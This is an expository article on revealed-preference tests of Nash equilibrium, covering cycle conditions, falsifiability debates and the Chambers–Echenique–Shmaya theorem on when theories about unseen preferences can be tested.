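# Testing for Nash equilibrium from observed choices: revealed-preference conditions, the existence of tests, and what they show about players' objectives

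## What does it mean to test for equilibrium without knowing the payoffs?

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends partly on what the others do. Its best-known prediction is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, from which no player would gain by switching alone. To work out a game's equilibria, an analyst needs to know who the players are, which actions each can take, and how each ranks the possible results. An outside observer can often find out the first two, but the rankings are harder to learn because the observer sees only what people did.

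This makes equilibrium hard to test. Ray and Zhou (2000) point out in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* that when a prediction fails, either the players did not play according to the theory or the analyst had their preferences wrong. A successful prediction doesn't establish equilibrium either, because players who follow some other rule may happen to do what the theory predicted from mistaken preferences. Some economists therefore drop the assumed preferences and ask whether any preferences would make the observed choices an equilibrium. Finding such preferences, one ordering per player, is called rationalising the choices. If none exist, the choices refute the claim that the players were in equilibrium.

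### One person choosing from menus

The method comes from the theory of individual choice. Suppose someone picks tea when coffee is also on offer. Economists call this a revealed preference for tea over coffee. Later the same person, offered tea, coffee and juice, picks coffee. If the person ranks drinks without ties, no single ranking fits both choices, because the first requires tea to rank above coffee and the second requires the reverse. These two choices are therefore enough to refute the claim that the person always takes their favourite available drink.

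A contradiction can also involve more than two choices. Someone who takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has made no two choices that clash, but the three together form a cycle, and no ranking contains a cycle. The strong axiom of revealed preference forbids such cycles of any length. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, state it in a form that allows for ties. They write R for an observed weak comparison ("at least as good as") and P for an observed strict one ("better than"). The axiom forbids any cycle in which every link is an R or a P and at least one is a P. A cycle of R links alone is allowed, since a person who is indifferent among all the items could produce it. Conversely, if the data contain no forbidden cycle, some complete and transitive ranking fits every observation.

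Economists first worked this out for shoppers, whose menus are the bundles they can afford at given prices. In 1966 Marcel Richter gave a condition, congruence, that applies to any collection of menus and lets a person choose several equally good items from one menu. Say that a chain leads from x to y if the person chose x when a second item was available, chose that item when a third was available, and so on down to y. Congruence requires that if a chain leads from x to y, and the person chose y from a menu that also contained x, then the person chose x from that menu too. In the drinks example, a chain leads from tea through coffee to juice, so congruence fails because the person chose only juice from the menu of tea and juice. As Lee (2011) reports in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, Richter's theorem states that choices fit a complete and transitive ranking exactly when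 they are congruent, even if the observer has seen only some of the possible menus.

### From menus to game forms

No single player chooses the result of a game. Suppose there are two players, where the first chooses U or D (up or down, the rows of a table) and the second chooses L or R (left or right, the columns). The players and the actions open to each make up a game form, written {U, D} × {L, R}. It becomes a game only when each player also has preferences over the results. A strategy profile is one action for every player, so this form has four: (U, L), (U, R), (D, L) and (D, R). With more players, a profile is usually written (s_i, s_-i), which separates player i's action from those of the others. A unilateral deviation is a change of action by one player while all the others keep theirs. From (U, L), the first player can reach (D, L) and the second can reach (U, R), but neither can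 reach (D, R) alone.

The formal definition, as in Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, is that a profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

(s_i, s_-i) ≽_i (t_i, s_-i) for every action t_i open to player i,

where ≽_i means "player i ranks at least as high as". The ranking has to cover every pair of profiles and be transitive. Nothing in the definition calls for numbers or for strength of feeling. Equilibria here are in pure strategies, meaning that players pick actions outright and do not randomise.

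The counterpart of a menu is a restricted version of the form. A road closure may take one route away from one driver, say, while the other driver keeps both. Deleting actions from {U, D} × {L, R} leaves four smaller forms in which one player still has two actions and the other has one, and four trivial forms with a single profile each. Lee calls a form a line if at most one player has more than one action. His introductory example records what two players chose from the full form and from its lines:

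| Game form | Profiles chosen |
|---|---|
| {U, D} × {L, R} | (U, L) and (D, R) |
| {U, D} × {L} | (U, L) |
| {U, D} × {R} | (D, R) |
| {U} × {L, R} | (U, L) |
| {D} × {L, R} | (D, R) |

Two people who want to coordinate, like drivers who must keep to the same side of the road, would choose this way, so such preferences rationalise the whole table.

To find rationalising preferences, or to show that none exist, the observer extracts comparisons from the choices as before, but only for unilateral deviations. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, ranks profile s above s' for player i if the players chose s when i could have moved to s' by changing only their own action. If the players choose (U, L) from the full form, the observer can infer that the first player likes (U, L) at least as much as (D, L), and that the second likes it at least as much as (U, R). The observer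 learns nothing about how either player ranks (D, R). Ray and Zhou note that if a player cannot turn one result into another alone, no observed choice will ever show how that player ranks the two.

Each comparison reveals only one player's preference, so choices that would be inconsistent for a single person can be consistent for two players. Suppose the players chose (U, L) from {U, D} × {L}, (D, L) from {D} × {L, R}, (D, R) from {U, D} × {R}, and (U, R) from {U} × {L, R}. These choices would form a cycle of four if one person had made them, but neither player's own preferences contain a cycle. The first player prefers the combinations U with L and D with R, and the second prefers the other two. If these preferences are strict, the full game on {U, D} × {L, R} has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because at every profile one player wants to switch. Whatever profile the players chose from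 the full game, the five observations together would therefore refute equilibrium without the observer knowing any payoffs.

### Why money prizes do not settle the payoffs

The problem also arises in laboratory experiments, because the experimenter fixes the game form and how much money each subject earns at each profile, but not the subjects' preferences. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that reports of subjects violating Nash equilibrium are usually premature for this reason. Such experiments reject a combination of hypotheses about preferences, rationality and knowledge. His example is a small bargaining game in which a proposer can split a sum equally or offer the responder 10% of it, and the responder can accept the low offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts, so a proposer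 who splits equally looks like a counterexample. But if the responder would rather have nothing than accept 10%, the theory predicts the equal split.

The same point applies when players move simultaneously. *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2017) includes a game in which both players earn €4 at (U, L) and €7 at (D, R). At (U, R) the first player earns €8 and the second €3, and at (D, L) these amounts are reversed. For players who care only about their own earnings, this is a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is (U, L). If each player would rather see both earn €7 than take €8 and leave the other with €3, (D, R) is also an equilibrium. Lee raises a further possibility, that players care about their earnings relative to the other's. A symmetric table like this one then becomes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain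 is the other's loss. Such players would still end up at (U, L), so their choices in this game would not distinguish them from players who maximise their own earnings.

These motives are common enough to matter. Brunner and colleagues had 164 subjects rank eight pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to someone else, and only 54.9% always ranked a pair that paid them more above one that paid them less. A departure from this order need not change the equilibrium of a particular game, however, and the stated rankings were noisy. Subjects still played an action about a quarter of the time when their own ranking made it worse whatever the opponent did. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured preferences by finding, for each outcome of the game, the chance of a good payment that the subject valued equally. Roughly a third of the subjects in his prisoner's dilemma had preferences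 that were not selfish. Many subjects also cooperated even though, by their own reported valuations of the payments, defecting was better whatever the opponent did. Healy interprets this as a liking for the act of cooperating itself.

A revealed-preference test lets players rank strategy profiles in any order, for any reason. Some preferences will therefore always make a single profile, chosen once from one game form, an equilibrium. To refute equilibrium play, an analyst needs choices from several related game forms, or several choices from the same one. An analyst who also assumes, for instance, that everyone prefers more money for themselves gets further conditions to check, as Ray and Zhou observe, and so a stricter test. If the choices fail that test, the reason might be that the added assumption is false.

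### Two readings of "consistent with equilibrium"

Asking whether choices "are" the equilibria of a game is ambiguous, because a game may have several. Chambers and colleagues adopt the membership reading, under which the data pass if every observed profile is an equilibrium, even if there are other equilibria that the players never played. The exact reading requires the observed profiles to be all the equilibria of each game form and nothing else. Sprumont (2000) adopts this reading in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, and Galambos likewise assumes that the observer sees every profile the players would be willing to choose.

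Three observations are enough to separate the membership reading from the exact reading. Suppose the players choose (D, R) from {U, D} × {R}, (D, R) from {D} × {L, R}, and only (U, L) from the full form {U, D} × {L, R}. The coordination preferences described earlier make each of these choices an equilibrium, so the data pass on the membership reading, but they fail on the exact reading. The choice from {U, D} × {R} shows that the first player does not gain by leaving (D, R), and the choice from {D} × {L, R} shows the same for the second. Any preferences that fit these two choices therefore make (D, R) an equilibrium of the full form, so on the exact reading the players should have chosen it there too.

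Whether the absence of (D, R) counts against the players depends on how the data were collected. It is informative if the observer watched many plays of each form, or could ask the players which profiles they would have settled for. But if each form was played only once, as often happens outside a laboratory, then under the exact reading two drivers who settled on the left fail the test because the right would have done equally well.

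The membership reading has its own weakness, which is that any data pass if every player is indifferent among all profiles. Nobody then gains by deviating, so every profile of every form is an equilibrium. Chambers and colleagues therefore require strict preferences, with no ties between profiles. Bossert and Sprumont (2002) rule out ties for the same reason in *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice*, a study of cooperative group decisions. If the players choose (U, L) from the full form on one day and (D, L) on another, the first player would have to rank each strictly above the other, so the data fail the test, even though an indifferent player could have produced them. The exact reading can allow ties, because on that reading completely indifferent players would choose every available profile. In the three-observation example, the first line rules out complete indifference, because the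 players left (U, R) unchosen.

Paul Samuelson opened the study of revealed preference in 1938. His work on consumers and Hendrik Houthakker's 1950 work led to the strong axiom, and Richter extended the analysis to arbitrary menus in 1966. All of this concerned one chooser at a time. Yanovskaya characterised the joint choices that fit Nash equilibrium in 1980, and Sprumont did so in 2000 with two conditions on how choices from larger and smaller game forms must be consistent with each other, while Ray and Zhou studied games in which players move in turn. Crescenzi has since used almost the same two conditions in a set of axioms that single out Nash equilibrium when everyone's preferences are observable. In 2017 Chambers and colleagues proved more generally that a test exists for a wide class of theories, including Nash equilibrium.

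### What every test takes for granted

On either reading, the observer combines choices from different game forms, which makes sense only if the players' preferences stay the same from one form to the next. But preferences can depend on the form itself. Weibull cites experiments by Armin Falk and colleagues on a bargaining game much like his own, where how often responders rejected an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. A 10% offer may seem mean if the proposer could have offered an equal split, and less so if the only alternative was to offer nothing. Taking an action away from the proposer may then change how the responder ranks the remaining results, and the observer would mistake this change in preferences for a failure of equilibrium.

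The observer must also know which actions were available, because every revealed comparison assumes that a player could have moved to some other profile and did not. If the observer includes an option the player never had, the resulting comparison is false and may create a spurious contradiction. On the membership reading, overlooking a real option leaves out comparisons and makes the test too easy to pass.

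Galambos adds that the forms are one-shot encounters whose order does not matter, and that the players know their own preferences and possibly each other's, so only the observer lacks this information. In practice, players often don't know each other's preferences either. Brunner and colleagues looked at 147 decisions in which a subject had a single equilibrium action and could identify it only by knowing how the opponent ranked the results. Subjects played that action about 29% of the time without the opponent's ranking and about 51% of the time when the experimenters showed it to them.

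## Can a claim about unseen preferences be refuted by finite data?

The claim that players were in equilibrium means that some preferences exist that fit their choices. Claims that something exists are hard to refute. Chambers and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory. One black swan refutes "All swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "There is a black swan", because there may be a black one where nobody has looked. "There are preferences that fit these choices" has the same form, so even if an observer tries a thousand rankings and none of them fits, another still might.

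Yet a few choices among tea, coffee and juice were enough to refute such a claim for every ranking at once, because any ranking that fitted the cycle would have had to place tea above itself. It isn't obvious that such an argument always exists. Perhaps some patterns of choice fit no preferences at all, even though every finite part of them fits some. Chambers and colleagues worked out when this can happen, for economic theories in general, in a 2010 working paper and their 2017 article.

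### The dispute over whether maximisation is refutable

Economists had already argued about this for individual choice. In 1981 Lawrence Boland maintained that nobody could refute the hypothesis that people maximise, because of its logical form: "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". The philosopher John Watkins had called such claims "all-and-some" statements in the 1950s. One of his examples was that every metal has a melting point. A metal that stays solid at every temperature a laboratory tries may still melt at a higher one. Boland reasoned similarly that a person who isn't maximising one thing may be maximising another.

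Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, replied with a cycle of three choices like the one among tea, coffee and juice. No function V that assigns a number to each bundle can represent such choices, because it would have to give one bundle a higher number than itself. Three observations therefore rule out every possible V.

Herbert Simon had given a simpler case in 1985, the theory that there is a constant k such that y = kx in every observation. If one observation has x = 1 and y = 2, and another has x = 2 and y = 5, the first needs k = 2 and the second needs k = 2.5, so the theory is false. Simon's explanation was that k is a theoretical quantity. It can't be observed directly, and the claim that it exists amounts to a claim about how x and y are related. A unicorn, by contrast, could be observed, so a failed search for one leaves open that it is somewhere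 else.

Mongin thought this distinction was right but insufficient. If the theory says instead that for every observation there is a k with y = kx, then k is just as theoretical, but the theory fits any data in which x is never zero, since each observation gets its own k. The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in games too. If the players chose one profile from each game form, an observer who can make up new preferences for each game form can fit any choices, so only the claim that one set of preferences fits the choices from every game form can be refuted. Most of the test therefore depends on the assumption that preferences stay the same across game forms, which Weibull's examples put in doubt.

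Mongin's own explanation relied on a distinction in logic between claiming that an individual exists ("there is a unicorn") and claiming that a function exists ("there is a function V"). In the second case, one can drop the words "there is a function V" and name the unknown function U. Herbert Bohnert proved in 1967 that this leaves all the consequences in the original vocabulary unchanged. The remaining statement begins with "for all", and philosophers ordinarily regard such statements as refutable.

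Simon and Mongin thus showed that data can refute some consequences of the maximisation hypothesis, though it may have others that data can't refute. Mongin's version of consumer theory assumes that preferences are continuous, meaning that if bundle a is strictly better than bundle b, bundles close enough to a are also better than b. He notes that no finite number of observations can contradict this assumption. It is harder to determine whether all of a theory's claims are refutable than whether any of them are.

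### Separating what the observer sees from what the theory assumes

Chambers and colleagues approach that question with model theory, the branch of logic that studies which collections of objects satisfy which axioms. They start from a relational language, which lists symbols for relations and the number of items each relation connects. For example, "is a menu" applies to one item, and "is at least as good as" connects two. A structure is a set of items and the relations that hold among them, such as three drinks and the information that someone strictly preferred tea to coffee and coffee to juice. A theory is any class of structures that is closed under isomorphism, meaning that renaming the items in a structure doesn't change whether it belongs to the class.

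Some relations are observable and others are not. For one person's preferences, the observable relations are R, a weak comparison that the person's choices have revealed, and P, a strict one. The theory adds two relations that nobody sees: the person's ranking ≽ ("at least as good as") and its strict part ≻ ("better than"). It consists of five axioms:

1. For all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
2. For all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
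3. For all x and y, x ≻ y exactly when x ≽ y and not y ≽ x.
4. For all x and y, if x R y, then x ≽ y.
5. For all x and y, if x P y, then x ≻ y.

Each of these is a universal sentence, meaning that it begins with "for all", contains no "there is", and makes a statement about the items using only "and", "or", "not" and "if". An observer who could see the ranking could easily refute any of the five. For example, three items with x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z would refute the second. The only difficulty is that ≽ and ≻ cannot be observed.

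Erasing ≽ and ≻ from every structure that satisfies the five axioms leaves a class of structures with only R and P. Chambers and colleagues call this class the projection of the theory and write it as F(T), where T is the theory in the full language and F is the language of observable relations. A pattern of observed comparisons belongs to F(T) exactly when some ranking can be added to it that satisfies all five axioms. The projection is therefore a more precise form of the existence claim, "some ranking fits".

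To test it, one wants axioms that hold for exactly the patterns in F(T) but mention only R and P. For preferences the strong axiom of revealed preference does this. Written out in full, it is an infinite list of universal sentences, one for every length of cycle k and every way of choosing each relation S₂, …, Sₖ to be R or P:

for all x₁, …, xₖ, it is not the case that x₁ P x₂ and x₂ S₂ x₃ and … and xₖ Sₖ x₁.

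Infinitely many axioms about observable comparisons have now replaced the five axioms about an unobservable ranking. A computer program can still print them, one length at a time. Chambers and colleagues call an axiomatization effective if a program can list its sentences so that each one appears after a finite time. They don't limit the program's running time or memory.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Chambers and colleagues does for theories in general what Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker did for consumers. Suppose the unseen parts of a theory T are all relations, and T would have a universal axiomatization if those relations were visible. Then F(T) has a universal axiomatization that mentions only observable relations. If the axiomatization of T is effective, F(T) has an effective one too.

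A theory of unseen preferences is therefore testable if it would consist only of "for all" statements were the preferences observable. This result also extends Mongin's reply to Boland. Mongin had argued that the maximisation hypothesis has refutable consequences. By Theorem 1, a theory of this form has no content beyond its refutable consequences, because any pattern of observable facts that satisfies all of them also fits some specification of the unseen relations.

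A corollary allows the observer to take some background facts for granted, even if they are not universal. In choice from menus, for example, the observer sees the alternatives, the menus, which alternatives belong to which menu, and which ones the person chose. The background includes an existence claim, that the person chose something from every menu. The unseen ranking has to be complete and transitive and to satisfy two further conditions. If the person chose x from a menu containing y, then x ≽ y. And if x and y are both on a menu, x ≽ y, and the person chose y, then the person chose x too. Together with the background fact, these conditions ensure that the person chose exactly the best items. If x is at least as good as everything on the menu, it is at least as good as whatever the person chose, so the person must have chosen x as well. All four requirements on the ranking are universal,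 so the corollary yields a test. This agrees with Marcel Richter's earlier work, which gave the condition of congruence for the same theory.

The theorem also covers cases where nobody has a convenient condition. Suppose an outsider sees how a committee ranks pairs of options and wants to know whether a fixed number of members, each with a strict ranking, could have produced that ranking by majority vote. The members' rankings are unseen relations, and the axioms linking them to the committee's ranking are universal, so a test exists. Researchers had explicit axioms for a committee of two that ranks one option above another only when both members agree, but most of the known results for majority voting let the number of members vary.

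### Why the theorem holds

The proof relies on a result that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1954. Tarski showed that a class of structures has a universal axiomatization exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It is closed under isomorphism, so that renaming the items never takes a structure out of the class.
- It is closed under substructures. A substructure consists of some of the items, with all the relations that hold among them.
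- If every finite substructure of a structure belongs to the class, so does the structure itself.

F(T) meets the first condition because a ranking that fits the data still fits after the items are renamed in both. It meets the second because a ranking of a hundred drinks also ranks any ten of them, and a sentence that holds for all hundred also holds for those ten.

The third condition takes more work. Suppose the observed comparisons cover infinitely many items, and for every finite selection of items, some ranking fits. The proof has to show that a single ranking fits all the comparisons, but the rankings for different selections may disagree. If the data contain no comparison of tea and juice, for example, one ranking may put tea higher and another may put juice higher.

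Chambers and colleagues do this by treating each possible fact, such as "tea ≽ juice", as a separate statement that is true or false. Specifying a ranking then means assigning true or false to every such statement. The assignment must meet two kinds of requirement. Statements about R and P must agree with what the observer saw, and every axiom must hold whenever particular items replace its variables. The first axiom, for example, requires that "tea ≽ juice" or "juice ≽ tea" be true. With infinitely many items, there are infinitely many requirements.

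Any finite set of these requirements mentions only finitely many items. By assumption, some ranking fits the data on those items, and we can satisfy the requirements by counting a statement as true when it agrees with that ranking. Since every finite set of requirements can be satisfied, the compactness theorem of logic guarantees that some assignment of truth values satisfies all of them. That assignment defines a ranking of the whole set of items.

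When the statements form a list, we can prove compactness by giving each statement a value in turn, making sure that any finite set of requirements can still hold alongside the values given so far. At least one of the two values always allows this. If neither did, one finite set of requirements would conflict with "true" and another with "false", so the two sets combined could not hold alongside the earlier values, which we had ruled out. Once every statement has a value, each requirement holds, because it involves only finitely many statements. For larger sets of items, the argument needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. The proof therefore does not show how to find the ranking.

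It remains to show that a program can list the axioms of F(T). We can take these axioms to be all the universal sentences that follow logically from the axioms of T and mention only observable relations. Each such sentence has a proof, which is a finite string of symbols, so a program can go through all strings in order of length, check which are valid proofs from the axioms of T, and print every conclusion that has the right form. With the five preference axioms, it would eventually find a proof that x P y implies x ≻ y, which rules out y ≽ x, whereas y R x implies y ≽ x. It would then print "for all x and y, not both x P y and y R x", which is the shortest case of the strong axiom involving two items. The program would also print many useless sentences. The theorem establishes that a list exists, but finding a condition as compact as "no cycles" is a separate task for each theory.

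### Unseen functions and claims of existence

The restriction to unseen relations matters. Consider the theory that every man in the universe can be paired with exactly one woman, and every woman with exactly one man. The observer can tell men from women but can't see who is paired with whom. A sample of three men and one woman doesn't refute the theory, since the missing partners may be outside the sample. The theory can be false even if there are infinitely many men and infinitely many women, because infinite sets can differ in size, as the whole numbers and the real numbers do. Chambers and colleagues point out that no axiom about who is a man and who is a woman could rule out this case.

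The failure is surprising because the theory's two axioms look universal. If f(x) is the partner of x, they state that f(f(x)) = x for all x, and that for all x exactly one of x and f(x) is a man. But a function has a value for every item, so using f already assumes that everyone has a partner. If we write the pairing as a relation instead, we have to add this assumption as an axiom, "for every x there is a y paired with x", which is not universal. The theory therefore fails Tarski's condition of closure under substructures, since three couples satisfy it but the three men with only one of the women do not.

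An axiom that asserts existence can cause the same problem in a theory without functions. In 1971 Joseph Sneed reported an example, which he credited to the logician Dana Scott, in which a theory has no universal axiomatization and its projection has no axiomatization in observable terms. Two years later Raimo Tuomela showed that even an infinite list of such axioms would not be enough. Economists sometimes assume that consumers are never satiated, so that for every bundle there is a better one. This is also an existence claim, and the better bundle may always be one that nobody has offered yet.

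### From refutable in principle to refutable in practice

Even a universal axiomatization is of little use if nobody can tell which sentences are in it. Chambers and colleagues show this with an invented theory about love. A love cycle of size k is a ring of k people, each of whom loves the next person and nobody else in the ring. A scientist picks a set C of whole numbers and proposes that no love cycle has a size in C. Whatever C is, this theory has a universal axiomatization, with one sentence for each size in C.

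If a program can list the members of C, a critic who finds a love cycle whose size k is in C can refute the theory by running the program until k appears. But suppose all computer programs are numbered, and C contains the numbers of those that run for ever. No program can list this set. A critic might then find a cycle of 5,000 people that violates the theory, but have no way to show that program 5,000 never stops, and so no way to show that the theory is false. An effective axiomatization rules out such cases, which is why Theorem 1 covers effectiveness as well as universality.

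Effectiveness doesn't guarantee that one can confirm that data agree with a theory. If C contains the numbers of the programs that eventually stop, a computer can list C by running all programs side by side and noting the number of each one that finishes. A love cycle of size k refutes the theory if program k stops. But if program k is still running, the scientist can't always show that it will never stop, and so can't always show that the cycle is consistent with the theory.

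This second problem rarely arises in economics, because T usually has a finite number of axioms. Chambers and colleagues report that this is true of every natural economic application they know. With finitely many axioms and finite data, an observer can try every possibility for the unseen relations. Three drinks, for example, have only thirteen possible rankings, counting those with ties, even though there may be infinitely many utility functions. The data refute the theory if none of the thirteen rankings fits, and are consistent with it otherwise.

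Exhaustive search can settle whether any finite data set is consistent with the theory. Theorem 1 adds that if the world as a whole is inconsistent with the theory, some finite part of it is too, but the theorem does not limit how large that part must be. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) link this size to the number of axioms about observables. If the language has finitely many symbols, finitely many such axioms are enough exactly when some fixed size of data set is large enough to expose any violation. In classical demand theory, two observations are enough to expose any violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids only direct contradictions between pairs of choices. No fixed number is enough for the strong axiom, because a cycle of a thousand items may contain no shorter cycle.

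Exhaustive search also becomes slow. Ten items have about 102 million rankings with ties allowed, and the number grows faster than exponentially. Ronen Gradwohl and Eran Shmaya therefore propose, in *Tractable Falsifiability* (2015), to call a theory falsifiable only if every observation that conflicts with it comes with a short proof of the conflict. They define "short" with tools from computational complexity, and they give examples of economic theories that are falsifiable in Popper's sense but not in theirs. The strong axiom meets their standard because anyone who finds a cycle can write it down for others to check link by link, without looking at any rankings. Whether equilibrium in games also meets it depends on which game forms the observer has seen.

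### Eliminating unknown numbers

Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that a test exists for market equilibrium in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (1996), two decades before the general theorem. In this equilibrium, every consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and prices make total purchases equal total supply. The claim being tested is again that some unseen utility functions fit the data.

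As Chambers and colleagues describe it, Brown and Matzkin's method has two steps. The first uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat to replace the unknown utility functions with a finite number of unknown quantities that must satisfy certain polynomial inequalities. The second uses the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem to eliminate those unknowns. For example, a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0 exists exactly when b² ≥ 4c. One can't check whether such an x exists by trying values one after another, but the inequality involves only b and c. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, unknowns can be eliminated in this way from any finite system of polynomial inequalities, and an algorithm can work out the conditions that remain.

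Brown and Matzkin's elimination method requires a theory to be expressed in numbers and polynomials. The general theorem doesn't need numbers, so it applies directly to players' rankings of strategy profiles. But the compactness argument doesn't show what the axioms look like, whereas elimination produces a specific set of inequalities for the data at hand. The two approaches go back to different theorems of Tarski.

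### When the observer cannot see that a relation is absent

So far the observer has known, for any two items x and y in the data, whether x R y holds. Real records have gaps. Someone may have chosen x over y and y over z without ever facing x and z together. In 1973, Simon and Guy Groen defined testability for data without such gaps, which Chambers and colleagues consider too restrictive for economics. They allow a data set to be any partial collection of facts. A data set refutes a theory if no structure that the theory allows contains all of its facts.

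With gaps in the data, a universal theory may be impossible to refute. For example, an observer who can record that a swan is white, but not that it isn't, can never refute "All swans are white", because a missing entry may only mean that nobody checked. Chambers and colleagues prove that data could expose every departure from a theory exactly when the theory can be axiomatized by sentences of the form "these facts never all hold together". The strong axiom has this form, since each of its sentences forbids a particular cycle of observed comparisons. If the observer can record the absence of every relation as well as its presence, any universal sentence becomes equivalent to sentences of this form, and the two notions of testability coincide.

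If an observer can record that one item is at least as good as another, but never that it is not, then no data can refute the theory that a person has a complete and transitive ranking, because someone indifferent among all the items could have produced any record. The membership reading therefore needs strict preferences. The exact reading does not, because it counts an unchosen profile as an observed rejection by the players.

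The 2014 version of the paper defines a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. This is what remains after dropping every claim that data could never contradict. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, describe it as the set of all the theory's falsifiable predictions. Utility theory includes claims beyond its empirical content. For example, a consumer might always prefer the bundle with more food and compare the amounts of clothing only when the food is equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, but if both goods are perfectly divisible, no function that assigns a real number to each bundle can represent it. The consumer therefore violates the theory that people maximise a utility function, but no finite set of choices can show this, because some utility function fits any finite number of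 this consumer's choices. Finite choice data cannot distinguish the theory that people maximise utility from the theory that they have a consistent ranking.

Two claims can also have more empirical content together than they have separately. Suppose the first claim is that every bird on a lake has a ring on its leg, and the second is that no ringed bird is ill. Observers can spot a ring or an illness but can never be sure that a ring is absent. No observation could refute the first claim, and only seeing a bird that is both ringed and ill could refute the second. Yet seeing any ill bird refutes the two together. According to Chambers and colleagues, this happens only when at least one of the claims is not fully refutable by itself.

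## What does the general theorem establish for Nash equilibrium?

Chambers and colleagues (2017) apply Theorem 1, their general result on unobserved relations, to games. They treat Nash equilibrium as one of a family of theories that differ only in which players can change their actions together.

### Groups that may deviate together

The theorem concerns a finite set of players and a list Γ (capital gamma) of groups of them. The members of each listed group can change their actions jointly while everyone else keeps theirs. A strategy profile is a Γ-Nash equilibrium if no listed group has a joint change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Because preferences are strict, this means that for every joint change open to a listed group, at least one member prefers the original profile.

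| Groups on the list Γ | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| Each player alone | Nash equilibrium |
| All the players together, and no smaller group | Pareto optimality: no other available profile is better for everyone |
| Every possible group | Strong Nash equilibrium |
| Every group with more than half the players | A form of majority rule |

These theories make different predictions in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If players care only about their own earnings, the only Nash equilibrium is (U, L). This profile isn't Pareto optimal, because moving together to (D, R) would raise each player's earnings from €4 to €7. The other three profiles are Pareto optimal, but in each one some player gains by switching alone. The game therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium.

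### What Proposition 11 states

The observer knows which actions exist, which sets of actions make up each game form, and which profiles the players chose from which forms. The only background requirement is that players choose from the actions open to them. The membership reading applies, and the observer need not have seen every game form. The unseen relations are each player's ranking of profiles. With n players, a ranking compares two profiles of n actions each, so it is a relation among 2n actions.

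Proposition 11 concerns the theory that some strict rankings make all the observed profiles Γ-Nash equilibria. For every list Γ, given the background requirement, this theory has a universal axiomatization about observables, and a program can list the axioms.

The proof describes the theory as if the rankings were observable. Its central axiom applies to each group on the list and each member k of that group. Suppose the players chose profile x, and the group could have produced a different profile x′ by changing its own actions. If k ranks x′ at least as high as x, then some other member of the group ranks x at least as high as x′.

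A group of one has no other members to object, so the axiom rules out the player ranking x′ at least as high as x. Since the ranking is complete, the player must strictly prefer x to x′. This is the definition of Nash equilibrium without ties. The remaining axioms require each ranking to be complete, transitive and free of ties. All the axioms are "for all" statements, and there are finitely many of them, so Theorem 1 applies.

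### Deriving the test

Proposition 11 guarantees that a test exists but doesn't write it out. For Nash equilibrium on the membership reading, we can derive one from the definitions. Write

(s_i, s_-i) P_i (t_i, s_-i)

if the players chose (s_i, s_-i) from a game form in which player i could have taken the different action t_i. This is the revealed preference relation introduced earlier, in a strict form because the theory allows no ties. The data pass the test exactly when no player's relation P_i contains a cycle.

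If the observed profiles are equilibria, player i must strictly prefer the left side of every such comparison to the right side. A preference ranking cannot contain a cycle, so if the comparisons form one, the observed profiles cannot all be equilibria.

Conversely, if P_i has no cycle and the data cover finitely many profiles, some profile must have nothing above it in P_i. Otherwise one could keep moving to a higher profile and would eventually revisit one, completing a cycle. Placing that profile at the top of player i's ranking, removing it, and repeating with the rest gives a complete strict ranking that agrees with every comparison in P_i. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that such a ranking also exists for infinite sets.

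The same construction gives each player a separate ranking. At every observed profile, each action a player could have switched to leads to a profile lower in that player's ranking, so every observed profile is an equilibrium. The rankings never conflict, because the definition of Nash equilibrium puts no condition on how one player's preferences relate to another's.

The test divides further, into a separate check for each player and each fixed profile of the other players' actions. These checks are enough because every comparison in P_i keeps the others' actions fixed, so a cycle can't move from one profile to another. Each check tests whether the player's choices against that profile are consistent, which is the strong axiom of revealed preference for one person. In *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, Galambos (2018) likewise describes the condition for the membership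 reading as a straightforward generalisation of the strong axiom. Galambos called it I-Congruence in an earlier work from 2004.

For an example, give the first player a third action M, and suppose the observer records three choices:

- (U, L) from {U, M} × {L, R}
- (M, L) from {M, D} × {L}
- (D, L) from {U, D} × {L, R}

Against L, the first player has revealed a preference for U over M, M over D, and D over U. These preferences form a cycle, so the choices are inconsistent with Nash equilibrium. If the last choice had been (D, R), the data would be consistent with equilibrium, because the preference for D over U would be revealed only against R, and the first player may rank the actions differently against R than against L.

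The test is also fast. With two players, ten actions each and a hundred observations, there are at most 1,800 comparisons (nine per player per observation), and a computer can check them for cycles almost instantly.

### When the data can fail the test

A contradiction can arise only if a player faces the same actions of the others more than once. Consider an observer who sees one profile chosen from {U, D} × {L, R} and one from {U, D} × {L}. There are four possibilities for the full form and two for the smaller one, which makes eight possible data sets:

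| Chosen from {U, D} × {L, R} | (U, L) from {U, D} × {L} | (D, L) from {U, D} × {L} |
|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | Passes | Refuted |
| (D, L) | Refuted | Passes |
| (U, R) | Passes | Passes |
| (D, R) | Passes | Passes |

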